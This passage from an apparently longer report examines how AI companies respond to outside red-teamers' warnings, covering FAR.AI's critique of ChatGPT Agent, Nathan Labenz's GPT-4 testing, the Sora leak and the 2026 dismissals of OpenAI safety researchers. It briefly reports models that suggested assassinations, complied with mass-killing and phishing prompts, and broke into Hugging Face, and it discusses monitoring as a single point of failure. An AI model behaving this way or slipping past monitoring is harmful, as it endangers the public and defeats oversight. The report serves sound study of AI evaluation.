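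Criticism of a system's design is harder to address than a list of flaws. FAR.AI, one of the private organisations that OpenAI uses, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities, but its most important criticism was of the design. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, FAR.AI openly criticised the safeguards because it thought they relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which could be a single point of failure. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI reworked whole parts of the agent's architecture in response to its red-teamers, a much larger change than a patch.

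### Repaired, delayed or cancelled

A company that takes a warning seriously can fix the safeguard, delay the release until it is fixed, or cancel the release. Only delaying or cancelling changes the decision that the tester objects to, but companies tend to describe all three responses as "acting on feedback".

Repairs are the only common outcome. The table above lists five cases in which a company changed its safeguards after a government institute's report, counting the unverified repair of GPT-5.5. In a sixth case, Anthropic changed the model itself, retraining Claude Opus 4 after Apollo's advice. The review of gpt-oss changed OpenAI's test method, so it belongs in none of these groups. The study's 25 documented responses can't be added to the total, because the study counts findings and some of them may come from the same cases.

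None of these cases is a documented cancellation of a release. Anthropic dropped an early version of Claude Opus 4, but a developer makes many early versions it never intends to sell, so it gives up far less by dropping one than by dropping a product.

None is a clear case of an outside tester's report delaying a release either. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 comes closest, since most customers had to wait. But OpenAI limited that launch at the US government's request, and nobody has publicly linked the request to a particular tester's finding. OpenAI's pauses in training that summer came after its own models had broken into other systems. The study may still include a delay, because it counts access restrictions as company responses. It counts its one binding action separately, as policy uptake, so that action is not evidence that a company chose to wait.

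The count of delayed launches is low partly because outsiders know little about launch dates. Companies rarely announce them far in advance. If OpenAI postponed a launch to the following month to fix a jailbreak, the public would see only the finished model and perhaps a line about improved safeguards. Some of the repairs made before release may therefore also have delayed a launch. A company could settle this by publishing when it received the tester's report, when it finished the repair, and what launch date it had planned at the time.

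Another possible reason companies seldom wait is that they can usually keep fixing problems while they launch. OpenAI deliberately did not tie the UK institute's biological testing to any one release, and it launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August while the testing continued. The arrangement gave the institute more time than a normal testing window and led to better safeguards. But when testing isn't tied to a launch, the tester has no natural moment to say that the launch should wait.

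Government requests are even harder to trace. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the confidential federal framework as a way to evaluate which frontier models can be released. After the group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus says revealed very little. If officials used the framework to ask a company to delay a release, the public might never learn of it.

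Such a request could be even harder to detect if it were made through informal contacts. Officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A warning that went from a government tester to the White House and then to a company by telephone could change a launch date without leaving a record that a study like the Belfer Center's could count.

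## What happened when testers went outside the agreed route

When a company does not act on a tester's report, the tester can take it to someone else. In 2022 a GPT-4 tester went to a member of OpenAI's board, and in 2024 early testers of OpenAI's video generator Sora opened the tool to the public. The two complaints had little in common, but OpenAI cut off access both times.

### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

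In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes how he first got access to GPT-4 as a customer. OpenAI was about to feature his company, Waymark, on its website, and emailed him a preview of the model in August 2022. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and became a red-teamer. He promised to tell OpenAI everything exactly as he saw it. He took no pay, although he later heard that others got $100 an hour. The essay doesn't give the confidentiality terms, which matter a lot for judging what OpenAI did next.

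Labenz tested the model for about 80 hours a week for two months. OpenAI had trained the early version to be purely helpful, so it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and gave names and reasons. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He also thought the red team was poorly run. It had about 30 members, only half of them active, and OpenAI gave them little guidance or feedback.

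Even so, Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4 because he expected the good to far outweigh the bad. But he warned that OpenAI did not have the model under control, that nothing he had seen on the red team suggested it was on track to gain control, and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety.

He went to OpenAI first. It thanked him for the feedback but would not discuss his questions about whether it had set conditions for releasing GPT-4 and what it would do if it still could not control more powerful models. He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he talk to the board. The director he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

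Labenz had also consulted a fellow red-teamer, who told OpenAI about their conversation. OpenAI called Labenz to a video meeting, said it had heard that he was talking to people outside the company, and removed him from the red team. When the director made enquiries, OpenAI's staff replied that Labenz was not to be trusted. The director then thanked Labenz, mentioned his "indiscretions" and said they would handle the matter internally.

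We have only Labenz's account of OpenAI's side. The reason it gave him has some basis, since he had discussed an unreleased model with friends outside the company, which most NDAs would forbid. Talking to a director is different, because a director oversees the company. Labenz does not make clear which conversations OpenAI meant.

Labenz's warning reached the board, which is more than most testers can expect. But the director seems to have judged it largely by management's opinion of Labenz. Using the model for an afternoon would have been a better check, since his main claims were about how it behaved.

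Labenz considered going to a journalist or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, and he found its safeguards far more effective than those he had tested. This reassured him, and in his November 2023 essay he gave OpenAI a lot of credit for its work on safety. But a phishing prompt from his red-team days had worked on every version of GPT-4 except the newest, which still complied with a subtler prompt. So his fears about control were at least partly right, though he had probably underestimated how much OpenAI would improve its safeguards before releasing the model.

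A tester in Labenz's position would be somewhat better off today, because OpenAI says its reporting line is open to some testers and that reports can reach the board. But OpenAI's policy would not obviously excuse his talks with friends. Labenz hopes red-teaming organisations will write protections into their agreements, and thinks it would help if the government established that companies cannot cut testers off for reporting concerns.

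### The Sora protest

In November 2024, hundreds of artists were trying Sora, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI said that taking part was voluntary and that the artists had no duty to give feedback or even use the tool. They only had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details.

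Some of Sora's testers objected to how OpenAI was using them. Their complaints were about pay and publicity, not safety. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) quotes their open letter, which complained that OpenAI had promised to make them testers, red-teamers and creative partners but was luring them into "art washing", or telling the world that Sora was useful to artists. The letter also complained about unpaid research and development. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* similarly describes a protest against the lack of pay and against pressure to talk only about Sora's good points.

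On 26 November, the group of artists published their access to Sora on the Hugging Face platform, and for a few hours anyone could use it to make ten-second videos (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). It is unclear whether they had first complained to OpenAI privately. OpenAI then apparently blocked every early user, presumably including many who had no part in the protest. It rejected the group's accusations and said the artists in the programme had helped it prioritise new features and safeguards.

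We can learn very little from this about how OpenAI treats objections to a release, because almost any company would cut off testers who gave the public an unreleased product. The complaint about publicity is more relevant, because a tester who has praised a product in public, or feels pressure to, will find it awkward to object later to its release.

Opening a model to everyone is the wrong way to raise a safety concern. If a microbiologist thought a model gave dangerous help with viruses, giving everyone access would make things much worse. Blocking all early users over one person's breach also gives testers a reason to report a colleague who seems about to go outside the company.

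### Contract workers

When Labenz raised his concerns, he knew which company he was testing for, had contacts there, ran his own business, and had friends who could put him in touch with a director. A contract worker who red-teams through a vendor may have none of these advantages.

Suppose such a worker notices that a model gives usable instructions for a poison, and thinks the developer should not release it. She may not know which version she is testing or when it will launch. If she tells the vendor's project manager, the manager may record the model's answer as a finding but leave out her objection to the release. If she persists, the vendor can stop offering her tasks. Because nobody has formally dismissed her, a journalist has no dismissal to report, and the developer can truthfully say that it never received a complaint.

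Public silence from contract workers would therefore be weak evidence that they have no concerns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of them had serious doubts about a model and each had a 2 percent chance of voicing them publicly. The chance that none of them would do so is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If we initially thought it equally likely that 50 workers had doubts or that none did, then after hearing nothing we should still put the chance of 50 worried workers at about 27 percent.

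Labenz's delay in speaking out supports this. He waited about a year to tell his story, partly to avoid popularising criminal uses of the model and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. People who depend on a vendor for their next task have a stronger reason to keep quiet than he did, and a smaller audience if they speak.

Developers could find out more than the public can about whether a vendor's workers object to a release. A contract could require the vendor to pass on any worker's view that a model is unsafe to release, in the worker's own words, and to report how many such views it received. If the vendor had asked its workers and reported none, that would be much stronger evidence that no one objected than the absence of news stories.

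### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three were employees, so the dispute is not about a tester's contract, but Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

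All three had to follow OpenAI's policies on sensitive information. The dispute is partly about how clear those policies were. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises an open letter in which the researchers called the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time". If so, Korbak and his managers could have disagreed in good faith about what he was allowed to tell METR.

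The researchers mainly wanted OpenAI to keep its most advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what the models are doing and why, and to keep working closely with outside assessors. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced development so that safety work can catch up. In September all three had publicly called for pacing or drawn attention to safety concerns.

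By their own account, they had worked through the company. They wrote that board members and executives supported Balesni's work on monitoring, and that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Korbak believed he was acting within OpenAI's policies. They published the four-page letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety bodies, on 8 October, after the dismissals.

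By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three also deny leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's newest model.

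OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking up. It said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' work and strongly agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI says it circulated the memo the day before the researchers published their letter. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

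Neither account is enough to show who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the three of mishandling, who received it or which policies they broke, and it did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the policies. METR declined to comment to NPR. A company may have good reasons to keep such details private, such as protecting other staff's privacy or avoiding a lawsuit. But the researchers cannot rebut an accusation if they do not know what it is, and Korbak says he does not know.

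OpenAI's statements also leave unclear whether sharing information with METR contributed to the dismissals, which is the question that matters most to outside testers. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But it told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of the case. Korbak may have given METR something he plainly should not have, or he may have done roughly what his job required and misjudged the limits.

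Employees like Korbak give testers documents and explanations, and carry the testers' doubts back to people who can act on them. OpenAI's complaint is about the information that went out, but a contact who is afraid of saying too much to METR may also talk to it less. METR would then have fewer chances to explain an objection, and the contact would understand the objection less well when it came up in a meeting. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the researchers' evidence comes from colleagues who were in touch with them.

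A company could reduce this risk by giving each contact a written list of what they may share with the assessor, the name of someone who can quickly approve sharing anything else, and a guarantee that they will never be penalized for passing on the assessor's concerns. The list would also have made this dispute easier to settle, because either side could have cited it.

The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside assessors much more limited access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. It signed METR as one of four assessors in November, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the two had preliminarily agreed on another test of its monitoring. It is harder to judge whether the dismissals led OpenAI to limit assessors' access. Critics thought the November terms were too narrow, but nobody has shown that the dismissals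 influenced them.

### Staying on the company's good side

With AI companies, "you have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan told Axios. If that were the whole story, testers who criticise a company in public should lose their access. Several did not:

| Tester | What the tester did | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Labenz, 2022 | Took concerns about GPT-4 to friends and a director | OpenAI removed him from the red team |
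| Sora's early testers, 2024 | Opened the tool to the public | OpenAI apparently blocked all early users |
| METR, April 2025 | Said publicly that it had little time with OpenAI's o3 | Tested GPT-5 a few months later |
| FAR.AI, 2025 | Openly criticised the design of ChatGPT Agent's safeguards | Tested GPT-5.5 in 2026 |
| METR, May 2026 | Found part of Anthropic's Risk Report inadequate | Received employee-like access in October |
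| METR and Redwood Research, August 2026 | Reported on the break-in at Hugging Face | METR signed with OpenAI in November; Redwood was not among the four assessors |

Whether testers keep their access seems to depend more on whether they follow the agreed terms than on how harshly they criticise the company. Labenz supported the launch of GPT-4 but lost his place after speaking to people whom OpenAI had not approved. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence under terms that Anthropic had accepted, and later got more access.

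But the testers who kept their access were also established organisations. If OpenAI had dropped METR after the Hugging Face investigation, journalists and senators would have noticed. Developers also need credible evaluators more than they did in 2022, because such evaluators are few and both the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord now call for outside assessment. An individual red-teamer is much less protected against losing access.

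The table also leaves out testers who lost access and never mentioned it, and criticism that testers held back to protect their relationship with the company, as METR has admitted doing to some extent. None of the criticism in the table was a public call to stop an upcoming launch. Such a call would hurt a company far more than a critical review months after the launch.

Testers' dependence on the developer may limit what they can examine more than it softens what they conclude. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation, allowing them data on only one week of the incident and limiting other access. METR and Redwood still published enough detail to embarrass OpenAI, though they called their investigation brief. An evaluator that reports honestly on what it saw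 can still miss a problem in the weeks it was not allowed to examine.

Redwood's absence from the November agreements is hard to interpret, because a company can drop a critic without announcing it. OpenAI had been in talks with Redwood in September. Redwood may have lacked staff or wanted different terms, or it may be waiting for a later phase. Developers could make such cases easier to judge by using each system card to name the outside testers who worked on the previous model but not the current one, and by letting each tester add a sentence explaining why.
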